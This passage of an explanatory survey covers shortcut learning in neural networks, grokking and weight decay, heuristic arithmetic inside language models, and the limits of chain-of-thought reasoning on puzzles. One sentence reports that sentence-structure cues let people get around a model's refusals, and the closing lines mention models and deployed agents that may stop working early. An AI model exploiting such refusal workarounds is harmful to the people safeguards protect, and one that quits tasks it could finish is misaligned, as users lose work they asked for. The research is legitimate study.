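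In images, size amplifies a feature's influence. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class, and a standard image network relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. They then trained networks to classify photographs of birds as land or water species. The more often the background matched the bird in training, the more birds on the wrong background the networks misclassified, and the effect was much larger than the training statistics alone would justify. Accuracy on those birds rose when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour. A network may rely on grass rather than a cow's shape partly because the grass fills more of the picture.

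### The cost of a rule and the cost of its errors

Availability explains why a network starts with the shortcut but not when it gives it up. The compression account of Marty and colleagues can put a number on that point. Sending the correct labels of N images to someone who already has the images, as a rule plus corrections, costs

total = bits for the rule + N × bits per example for its errors

In an invented case with two possible labels, a crude rule takes 100 bits to describe and is wrong on 5% of examples, while a better rule takes 5,000 bits and makes no errors. Correcting the crude rule's errors takes −0.05·log₂(0.05) − 0.95·log₂(0.95) ≈ 0.286 bits per example, including the examples it gets right, because the recipient has to know which ones to correct.

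| Training examples | Crude rule (total bits) | Error-free rule (total bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 386 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 2,964 | 5,000 |
| 17,000 | 4,969 | 5,000 |
| 50,000 | 14,420 | 5,000 |

The better rule requires 4,900 more bits up front but saves 0.286 bits per example, so it uses fewer bits overall only after about 17,000 examples. If the crude rule were wrong on 1% of examples, it would take about 61,000 examples.

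Marty and colleagues couldn't read the length of a rule from a network's weights, so they estimated it from how networks learn. They trained networks on larger and larger samples in which only one feature was informative, and added up the excess errors the networks made before mastering that feature. A rule is "short" by this measure if a network learns it from few examples. In practice, the account therefore balances a rule's errors against the amount of data needed to learn it, and gives little information about how much of the network the rule occupies.

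One experiment tested the account by training a small network to classify handwritten digits by whether they were 5 or higher. The digit's colour matched the right answer in 75% of images, while its shape always did. Networks with little training data relied on colour and those with more data relied on shape, which is the familiar case where more data removes a shortcut.

In another experiment, more data eventually made the problem worse. Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so a network using shape could be right at most 85% of the time. Colour alone could not predict the label, because it meant one thing in half of the images and the opposite in the other half. But a column of pixels at the edge of each image held one of 100 patterns, which indicated which meaning applied. A network that memorised all 100 could combine them with colour to predict every label, including the flipped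 ones. As the amount of data grew, reliance on shape first rose, then fell as the networks switched to the patterns. The memorised patterns would not help with images that had new ones.

The same arithmetic explains the switch. Correcting a 15% error rate takes 0.61 bits per example. If the rule based on shape takes 5,000 bits and memorising the patterns takes 50,000, memorising needs fewer bits in total after about 74,000 examples. The intended solution therefore needs the fewest bits only within a range of dataset sizes, with a crude shortcut needing fewer below that range and an elaborate one needing fewer above it. The network in the pneumonia case, which had learned to recognise hospitals, may have been trained on a dataset above that range.

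Across all settings, the dataset size at which the networks switched correlated almost perfectly (0.976) with the size the account predicted. But the networks switched gradually, while the ideal compressor switches abruptly. The task was also a toy one with easily separated features, and nobody has measured such switching points for a large model.

### Shortcuts in large language models

Language models now learn from far more varied text than MNLI, but they still benefit from its cues. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted every noun from the sentence pairs and asked eight large language models to judge what was left. People find many such pairs impossible to judge. The seven models that answered directly kept 36–70% of their above-chance performance on MNLI. On ANLI, a collection that people wrote to fool strong models, they kept 14–29%. The larger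 of two models trained on the same data did about as well without nouns as the smaller one.

The models might have memorised MNLI, which has been online for years. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis created 368 new pairs from recent Wikipedia text, some in MNLI's style and others without its best-known cues. When the nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs. Removing function words, which include cues such as "not", reversed this advantage. This shows that the cues are enough for a better-than-chance answer, but a model that relies on them when the nouns are missing may still use the whole sentence when it is intact.

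A more direct test sets the cue against the right answer, as HANS did. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) describes 620 video clips in which the words suggest the opposite of what the speaker feels, as in sarcasm or a polite refusal. Without special training, every multimodal language model tested scored far below chance. The clips were hard by design, since reversing a text-only model's answers gives 94.4% accuracy, but the multimodal models did not use the other evidence enough to overcome the misleading words.

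Language models can also use grammar as a cue. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that they associate sentence structures with particular subject areas, and that people can exploit this to get around a model's refusals. Outsiders can't check whether GPT-4o and Llama 4 were trained on the collection that contains the correlation, so the link to training data is uncertain for those two models. For images, *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 vision-language models on 124 misleading patterns and found that even the best models often relied on them.

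A model that answers without the necessary information, however, is not always using a shortcut. In *BenchMarker* (2026), models scored much higher on multiple-choice items that they could answer from the choices alone. But when the check also covered how the models reached those answers, the items with real shortcuts were slightly harder for them than the rest.

### What reduced shortcut learning

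The most direct remedy is to add training examples on which the shortcut fails. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its size, and three of the four models then did very well on HANS. The fourth had no access to word order. The improvement carried over to some, but not all, of the sentence types that the researchers had left out. BERT seems to have replaced one shortcut with another. It scored 0% on passive sentences for which the right answer was "yes", probably because the added passives had all called for "no".

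Fine-tuning on synthetic examples also helped the vision-language models in the SpuriVerse study handle misleading patterns, including ones they had not trained on, but their overall performance fell. One would expect this drop if some of their ordinary accuracy had come from shortcuts.

Another approach changes the loss so that learning the easy feature doesn't remove the gradient needed to learn others. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large output scores, a method called *spectral decoupling*. In their simplified model, this gives every training example the same moderate target score. If the easy feature is weak or misleading in an example, the model needs other features to reach that score.

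Pezeshki and colleagues tested their method on coloured digits, where colour agreed with the label in 80–90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, close to the 75% maximum that noise in the labels allowed. The network still learned colour, but with less confidence, so shape could outweigh it. In photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up under 1% of the training data, accuracy at recognising their hair colour rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell by three percentage points. The researchers warn that they tuned the method for the digit task on test data, which an engineer could not do if the shortcut were unknown.

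Shah and colleagues tried two common methods, combining the answers of several networks and training networks on inputs altered to cause errors, but in both cases the networks still didn't use the complex features. Combining networks can't correct their errors if they all rely on the same easy feature.

It is less clear whether reasoning before answering helps. Grok 4.7, the only reasoning model that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested, was the only one without a large gap between the two collections. With the nouns removed, it kept 43% of its above-chance performance on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. But this is one model tested on 400 items per task, and its reasoning can't be switched off, so its performance with and without reasoning can't be compared directly.

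*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) tested feedback that criticises a model's reasoning. Six language models answered 1,360 questions about cause and effect, and treated a correlation as a cause in 0.9% to 17.3% of cases. Four of the models corrected about 90% or more of their errors after feedback on the outcome alone. GPT-5.2 corrected only 24.5% that way, but 77.6% when the feedback pointed out flaws in its reasoning, such as a common cause it had not considered. For GPT-4 Turbo, the figures were 31.4% and 90.5%. Chang and Geng used an answer key to select the errors for this comparison, and the feedback changed the models' answers but not their weights.

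## When the cheaper solution is the general one

In the prime-counting task, a pressure toward small solutions would favour the list of answers when there are few tests and the general program when there are many. Some neural networks make a similar switch during training, memorising their examples first and learning the underlying rule much later. One explanation is that memorising requires larger weights, which training penalises.

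### Weight decay

The simplicity bias described earlier needs no explicit penalty, but engineers often add one, called *weight decay*. In its basic form, the loss becomes

loss = error on the training data + (α/2) · ‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights, its square root ‖w‖ is the *weight norm*, and α sets how strongly the extra term counts. At each step of gradient descent, this term shrinks every weight by a fraction η·α, where η is the step size. With η = 0.001 and α = 1, that fraction is 0.1%, so a weight that does nothing to reduce the error shrinks to 37% of its original size after 1,000 steps.

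Weight decay penalizes the size of the weights that store a solution, regardless of how much computation the solution takes to run. A weight of zero adds no penalty, so a large network can still hold a solution with a low total penalty.

### Memorising first, generalising later

In *grokking*, a network fits its training data, does badly on new data for a long time, and then generalises. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers like hours on a clock with 113 hours. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more. Its training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but failed on the others. After about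 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the finished network adds:

1. It turns each number into a position on a circle. The number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network represents by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines the two angles into the angle for a + b, using the standard trigonometric identities. A full turn brings the angle back to its start, which takes care of subtracting 113.
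3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which equals 1 when c is correct.

The network does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results. One circle with k = 1 would hardly separate neighbouring answers, because the correct answer would score 1 and an answer that is off by one would score 0.998. If the five circles count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and each neighbour scores about −2. When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network's output, performance fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved performance.

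Once the researchers knew the mechanism, they could look for it in earlier stages of training. The network memorised the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes. The circle mechanism grew from then until about pass 9,400, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Over the next 4,600 passes, the memorising parts of the network faded and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The sum of squared weights fell while the mechanism was forming and fell faster during this last stage. The sudden jump in accuracy therefore came at the end of a gradual change in the weights.

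### Output per unit of weight

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) start from the fact that a network that gets every training example right still has a cross-entropy loss above zero, so training can keep changing it. Larger scores for the right answers always lower the loss further, but they usually need larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Training settles where these two effects balance.

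Varma and colleagues use the term *circuit* for a mechanism inside the network that produces answers. A circuit's *efficiency* is the strength of its output per unit of weight norm. A circuit that needs a norm of 20 to give the right answer a score of 10 is more efficient than one that needs a norm of 40. If the network has memorised the data but the general circuit is more efficient, gradient descent can lower the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one, even though the training answers stay the same.

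Efficiency explains why the network switches from memorising to the general circuit, but the delay occurs only if the general circuit also takes longer to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation where gradient descent could adjust the strengths of two ready-made circuits. They saw grokking when the general circuit was more efficient but slower to learn. When they made it less efficient than memorising, it never grew. When they made both circuits equally quick to learn, the simulation generalised without a delay. They don't explain why the general circuit takes longer to learn.

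### The critical dataset size

A general rule already predicts any new training example correctly, so the weight norm it requires stays constant as examples are added. A memorising circuit gets nearly every new example wrong and needs extra weight to correct each error, so the norm it requires rises with the number of examples.

For very small datasets, memorising should be the cheaper of the two. Somewhere the costs cross, and Varma and colleagues call that point the *critical dataset size*. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that for a given output strength each memorised example adds m to the sum of squared weights, while the general circuit needs a fixed amount G. The costs are equal when

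m · D = G, so D_crit = G/m

With m = 1 and G = 900, the ranking flips at 900 examples. The weight decay coefficient α multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels, so stronger weight decay should not change the critical dataset size.

Each circuit's share of the output then depends on how fast the output grows as all the weights grow. Varma and colleagues proved that, for circuits with identical outputs on the training data, the circuit with the smallest weight norm supplies all of the output if doubling the weights at least quadruples the output. If the output grows more slowly, it comes from a mixture of circuits. In their simulation, doubling the weights multiplied the output by about 2.3, so each circuit's share is proportional to 1/(norm)³. The last column below uses that rule.

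| Training examples | Memorising (sum of squared weights) | General rule (sum of squared weights) | Share of output from the general rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 900 | 23% |
| 900 | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1,800 | 1,800 | 900 | 74% |
| 3,600 | 3,600 | 900 | 89% |

### Making a network unlearn the rule

To test the account, Varma and colleagues first measured how large a norm memorising and generalising networks each need to produce the same output, again on addition with 113 numbers. They trained pure memorisers on random labels, where there is no rule to learn. To get pure generalisers, they trained networks on large datasets and kept those whose output came almost entirely from the trigonometric mechanism. The memorisers needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, and the generalisers did not. The norms varied a good deal between runs, probably because different starting weights lead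 to different versions of the same circuit.

The account also predicts that a network that has learned the rule should go back to memorising if training continues on fewer examples than the critical size, because memorising is then the more efficient solution. Nobody had reported this before. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then continued on a small subset. Once the subset was small enough, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero, although the subset contained no new examples and the networks still got those examples right. The drop came at the same subset size for different strengths of weight decay, as expected, since α cancels out. They called this *ungrokking* and also found it in other arithmetic tasks.

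Near the critical size, both circuits might also contribute to the output. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and at least six settled at a middling accuracy on new pairs, in one case 83%. Many others stayed there for millions of passes before generalising fully.

The critical size depended on a network's history. Networks that had already learned the rule kept about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while one that started from random weights needed about 2,000 to reach the same level. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size an oversimplified concept. Even when one solution is more efficient than another, training may not find its most efficient version.

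### How much depends on weight decay

A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still presents grokking as a competition between circuits of different efficiency. In later experiments too, the timing of grokking depends heavily on the strength of weight decay. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), networks that learned addition and multiplication together took about 13,000 steps to generalise at a weight decay of 1 and about 98,000 at 0.1, and they never generalised without weight decay.

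Too much weight decay prevents learning altogether. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that a very small network grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, in 90% with a weight decay of 0.1, and in none with a weight decay of 1. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks with the highest weight decay could not even fit the training set. The best value also varies with the training method. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that it was 5,000 times as high for a transformer as for a simpler network trained with a different method.

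Networks can grok without a fall in their weight norm. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, rescaled the weights after every step to keep the norm constant. The networks still grokked, but holding the norm 10% higher roughly doubled the time they took. This is compatible with the efficiency account, because the more efficient circuit still produces the stronger output when the norm is fixed.

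Varma and colleagues called their explanation incomplete because grokking can also happen without weight decay. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. Once a network gets every training example right, the easiest way to lower the loss is to scale up all the scores, which changes none of the answers. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so when the right answer's score is about 17 higher than the others, the standard 32-bit calculation rounds the loss to exactly zero. The gradient for the right answer then disappears, and learning stops before the network generalises.

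Prieto and colleagues replaced the function that turns scores into probabilities with one less prone to this rounding. Networks then grokked without weight decay, while their weight norm rose substantially. In a second experiment, the researchers removed the part of each update that only rescales the weights, and networks learned the rule without memorising first. On this view, weight decay helps mainly by keeping the scores small.

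Grokking therefore doesn't require the weight norm to fall, but training may still favour efficient solutions. Prieto and colleagues cite a proof by Lyu and Li that, in a large class of networks, gradient descent keeps increasing the right answer's lead relative to the weight norm after the network has fitted the data. This is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency, and they had already cited Lyu and Li's work as a possible explanation for grokking without weight decay. Weight decay may still help a network retain the general rule. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network trained without weight decay generalised and later lost the ability, while the same set-up with a little weight decay stayed stable.

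### Finding the rule in time

A network can only switch to a more efficient solution if training has found it. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) saw no generalisation with 25% of the pairs or fewer, which they describe as a critical threshold. But they stopped training after 30,000 passes through the data, and one of Varma and colleagues' networks learned the rule from 12% of the pairs after about 18 million. Singh and colleagues' threshold therefore seems to be the amount of data below which training takes too long to find the rule, and to be well above the amount below which memorising is more efficient.

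Singh and colleagues trained a network to match the output probabilities of another network that had already learned addition with a different modulus. The new network then generalised from 20% of the pairs, with or without weight decay, while the norm of its weights rose. They take this as evidence against explanations based on weight decay. But the already trained network supplies information about the rule, which makes the rule easier to find, so the result is weak evidence about which solution takes less to store.

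A network can also learn the general rule first if that is quicker than memorising the examples. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how long transformers took to memorise random labels and to learn modular division. Memorising slowed sharply as the data filled more of a network's capacity, from roughly 37 passes through the data at 10% of capacity to 3,100 at 50% on their fitted curve. Some small networks had room to memorise the whole training set but learned the rule first because it was quicker. Consistent grokking began at about the network size where memorising became faster than learning the rule.

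### When low cost favours the rule

To favor the general solution, a penalty must also fall on something that solution uses little of. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) studies a linear task in which only a few inputs matter. Weight decay alone did not lead to the correct solution, because it squares the weights and so penalizes one large weight more than several small ones with the same total. A penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights did lead to it, after the usual delay. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (Kur, Rugina and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a similar task, a slight change in how size is measured can determine whether the smallest solution that perfectly fits the training data is exactly right or no better than always predicting zero.

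A preference for compact solutions therefore favours the general one when the training data are varied enough that every alternative incurs a larger penalty in training, and when training runs long enough to find it. In modular addition the only serious alternative is memorising, and its penalty grows with every example. Varma and colleagues expect realistic models to contain many circuits with a range of speeds and efficiencies, so a sharp switch between solutions is less likely in those models.

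A shortcut such as recognising cows by grass differs from pure memorisation because it is itself a rule that covers many examples with a fixed amount of weight, so only its exceptions need memorising. The rarer those exceptions are, the more data it takes before the general rule needs less weight than the shortcut and its memorised exceptions together, as with the crude rule in Marty and colleagues' compression account. If there are no exceptions, weight decay keeps favouring a shortcut that needs less weight than the general rule, however large the dataset becomes.

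## How limited computation leads to heuristics

Weight decay penalizes the weights a network uses to store a solution. A transformer is also limited each time it runs, because it has a fixed number of layers and sends every token through all of them. Within a layer, *attention*, the mechanism that lets each position draw on the ones before it, can compare a token with thousands of others in parallel. But a step that needs the result of an earlier step has to happen in a later layer, so a model with 50 layers can't work through 1,000 dependent steps one by one before it produces its next token.

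The model can instead use an equivalent calculation with fewer sequential steps, approximate the answer, or write intermediate results as tokens and read them back. An approximation can look just like an exact calculation as long as the inputs resemble the training data.

### Fewer steps, same answer

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied this with *automata*, simple machines that move from one state to another with each input:

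q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

Here q_t is the state after t inputs, σ_t is the latest input, and δ is a fixed table of transitions. A light switch is an automaton with two states (on and off) and two inputs ("flip" and "leave"). Going through 100 inputs in order to find out whether the light is on takes 100 dependent steps. Another way is to count the flips and check whether the number is odd. Attention can do the counting in parallel, so a single transformer layer is enough.

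Other automata need a more general trick, combining inputs before applying them. Two flips, for example, have the same effect as "leave". If a network merges neighbouring inputs in pairs, then keeps merging the results in pairs, 100 inputs take seven rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can simulate every automaton using a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, so doubling the length adds about one round. For many automata, the number of layers doesn't have to grow at all.

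Liu and colleagues call any such solution a shortcut, even if it is right on every input. It becomes a shortcut in the usual sense when a network learns only part of it. They trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. The networks saw only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so they could not have achieved this by memorising whole sequences.

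The networks did worse when the researchers changed the proportion of flips or made the sequences longer. On the light-switch task, accuracy fell for numbers of flips that had been rare in training. If each of 100 inputs is equally likely to be "flip" or "leave", more than 99% of sequences contain between 35 and 65 flips. A network can learn which of these numbers are odd without learning a general rule for oddness. It has then in effect stored a lookup table, like the program that lists six prime counts, and the table has no entry for 90 flips.

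A recurrent network, which updates one state after each input, made no such errors. Liu and colleagues trained a transformer to write down the state after every input and attend mainly to recent tokens, and it made no such errors either. The step-by-step solution generalised better but took longer to run.

These were small networks from 2022, but large models still show the difference between parallel and serial problems. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) measured how many reasoning tokens GPT-5.2 used as inputs grew. Token use levelled off when the model had to find the largest number in a list or check whether two strings were equal, while accuracy stayed near perfect. Token use kept rising with input size on problems that a transformer cannot solve in parallel, such as determining whether a path connects two points.

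### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Long multiplication has many steps that depend on earlier ones, because of the carries. In *Faith and Fate* (May 2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues reported that GPT-4 got only 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right. They also trained the older GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it to write out the steps. They then kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, in case the model would suddenly begin to generalize, which is known as grokking. One such run cost $50,000 and brought no improvement on larger problems.

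Even the wrong answers were often partly right. In 473 × 618 = 292,314, for example, the last digit depends only on 3 × 8, and the leading digits 4 and 6 place the product between 240,000 and 350,000. The middle digits depend on several smaller products and the carries between them. Dziri and colleagues calculated which digits of the answer one can predict from one or two digits of the input, and found that the models had learned these links. They conclude that the models match pieces of a problem to similar pieces in their training data instead of applying a general procedure.

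Dziri and colleagues inferred this from the models' answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the internal calculations of four language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The models had to answer short arithmetic problems, such as "226 − 68 =", with a single token. To find which parts of a model mattered, the researchers replaced one part's activity with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, the parts that mattered accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these problems. In each of the later layers, about 200 units (1.5% of the layer) were enough to do the arithmetic.

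Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the most important units to simple rules. One unit responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and made the numbers in that range more probable. Others responded when one of the two numbers in the problem fell within a certain range. Several rules together can give an answer that no single rule could. For example, if one unit makes numbers from 150 to 180 more probable and another does the same for numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 get a boost from both, and a third rule could single out 158.

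Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". It can produce accurate answers, since they studied only sums that the models got right. Nanda and colleagues found a very different mechanism in their network, which uses trigonometry to cover every case with one method. One likely reason for the difference is that their network trained only on modular addition, while sums are a tiny part of the text that a language model learns to predict. The heuristics were already the main mechanism early in the language models' training, so they did not replace an earlier algorithm.

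Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, make the same argument about implicit reasoning, in which a model works through several steps internally without writing them down. They use arithmetic problems because models can answer many factual questions just by linking names that often occur together. Transformers can learn to combine facts internally, but *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) describes demanding conditions. In one experiment it reviews, models succeeded only after grokking and needed training data with many combinations of facts. In another, they struggled when the two facts they had to combine came from different paragraphs of the training text.

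Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out intermediate steps. In *preliminary explorations on latent side task uplift*, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, solved half of the arithmetic problems when they contained about 5.2 operations, compared with 3.1 for GPT-4.1. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, found that Opus 4.5 could immediately answer half of the maths problems that take a competition participant 3.5 minutes, and that this time had been doubling every nine months. The human times are the model's own estimates, so the trend is more informative than the exact figure. Neither result shows whether newer models use better algorithms or more heuristics.

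### What a chain of thought adds

A model can get around the limit on serial computation by writing out the steps. Each pass through the layers produces a token, which the model reads at the bottom layer and can build on. A 50-layer model that writes a 1,000-token chain of thought can do up to 50,000 layers of calculation in sequence instead of 50, although only the chosen tokens carry results from the top layer back to the bottom.

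*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many simple steps models could carry out correctly in one reply. They managed only a few without a chain of thought, but with one, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

The content of the extra tokens matters. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes a test in which Opus 4.5 answered maths problems without reasoning. Adding meaningless text such as "Filler: 1 2 3" before the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. The filler gives the model more positions in which to calculate in parallel, but it cannot carry an intermediate result back to the bottom layer, because its content is the same whatever the model has calculated.

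A model with room for a long chain of thought may not use it to work out the answer. Some training methods directly reward short reasoning. In other cases, the model writes a long chain of thought but would have given the same answer without it.

### Answers that settle early

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (April 2026), Datta, Zhao and colleagues tested when a model's answer stops changing. They let a model write its full chain of thought, then went back and cut it off after each sentence. At each cut, they added an end-of-reasoning marker and the beginning of an answer, so the model had to answer at once. This gave them a sequence of answers, starting with the one the model would give without any reasoning.

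The answers often switched for a sentence or two and then switched back. Datta and colleagues therefore also counted only changes that lasted for several sentences. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Answer never changed | Tokens after the last change |
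|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 98.8% | 856 (57% of the reasoning) |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 867 (43%) |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 107 (45%) |
| Maths with a numeric answer | 23.5% | 1,193 (52%) |

The answer changed in about three-quarters of the maths problems, which are the most likely to need serial computation. The model therefore seems to use its chain of thought when a single pass is not enough, but to write one even when it isn't needed. The unneeded text uses extra tokens, but it can still hide a heuristic, because a reader may mistake it for the calculation that produced the answer.

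Datta and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether its current answer would be its final one. Stopping the reasoning once the classifier's confidence was high enough saved about 500 tokens per query and lost less than 2% in accuracy. On three harder benchmarks, including problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, 32–67% of the reasoning still came after the model last changed its answer.

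Those later tokens may still be useful. If a model checks its answer and finds it correct, the answer doesn't change, but nobody could have known in advance that the check was unnecessary. The models were also fairly small, at most 30 billion parameters, and Datta and colleagues say larger models may behave differently.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) reported that models wrote more reasoning tokens on harder problems, but only up to a point. If they used tokens only as needed, they would keep writing more as the problems got harder. The researchers used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least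 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks take at least 31 moves and 10 take at least 1,023.

Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size, which varied by model and puzzle. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they mostly remained far below their output limit. This reduction in reasoning was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt did not help, even though they then only had to carry it out.

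Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test had caused much of the failure. Some of the River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat, had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a three-person boat under the rules, yet the models scored zero for failing to solve these puzzles.

Lawsen also pointed to output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes 82,000, which exceeds the models' limit of 64,000. In someone else's replication, a model had written, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

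In a later version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles and the towers with more than 12 disks. They argued that their main finding did not depend on either, because models already failed at River Crossing with three pairs (11 moves) and at the Tower of Hanoi with about eight disks (255 moves). Lawsen had also noted that models failed well before they reached the output limit, and suggested that they stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write.

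But the models also made mistakes before they stopped. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. A preference for short answers would explain a correct list that ends early, but it doesn't directly explain an illegal move. Lawsen's test with programs shows that the models could give the correct method, but not that they could carry it out hundreds of times without a mistake.

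A small chance of error on each move can be enough to cause a sudden collapse. If a model has an independent 99% chance of getting each move right, it will complete 31 moves 73% of the time, 255 moves 8% of the time and 1,023 moves almost never. But random slips don't fully explain the collapse. When Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from one model, DeepSeek-R1, by making it always choose its most probable token, it solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18% when it chose tokens at random as usual.

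### Later retests

Several groups have since repeated the puzzles under different conditions. In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, so that it never had to write a long answer. It still began to fail at around eight disks and used fewer tokens per request on the towers it could not solve, which output limits can't explain. On River Crossing, by contrast, the model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs once the boat held four people. The hardest cases were those with only four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work. These results show that both sides of the dispute were partly right.

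Dividing the task into smaller pieces can prevent the collapse. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed more than a million moves, enough for 20 disks, by using a separate model call for each move. Models can therefore perform the individual steps but fail to sustain a long sequence of them in one text.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that this works better for some puzzles than others. They gave the models the best strategy and asked for one move at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the error rate was low at every step. In a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers, most steps were easy, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few of them wrong more than half the time. Taking a vote over repeated answers did not help with those steps, because the models kept making the same mistake. The difficult steps mostly differed between models, so they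 were not simply the hardest parts of the puzzle.

Working one move at a time, o4-mini solved none of the puzzles with 13 checkers on each side. When Pushkin and Abbé had the models plan eight moves ahead wherever their answers disagreed, o4-mini solved 76% of them. GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers on each side, which take 323 moves. Some errors that look like a lack of ability therefore depend on how much of the problem the model works through at once.

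Newer models still fail abruptly as puzzles grow. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often dropped by more than 50% once puzzles passed a certain size, which varied by task, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

The decline in reasoning length is less consistent. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% on the easiest puzzles to 5.7% on the hardest, but average reasoning length across the models tested grew several-fold. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 typically used four to six times as many reasoning tokens on items it got wrong as on items it got right. These models failed despite reasoning at length, which suggests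 that they were unable to solve the problems.

On research-level mathematics, however, the same model wrote less as problems became harder. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) looked only at failed attempts. Between the easiest and hardest levels, Opus 4.6's output fell from about 102,000 tokens to 74,000, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 31,000 to 20,000. The models also switched between strategies more often, which suggests that they abandoned each one sooner. Whether a model writes less on harder problems therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

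### Unable or unwilling?

A model that writes less on a hard problem may be unable to solve it, in which case more reasoning would be wasted, or it may be able to solve it but stop too soon. We can't tell which is true from the number of tokens. The same problem comes up with deployed agents that give up early.

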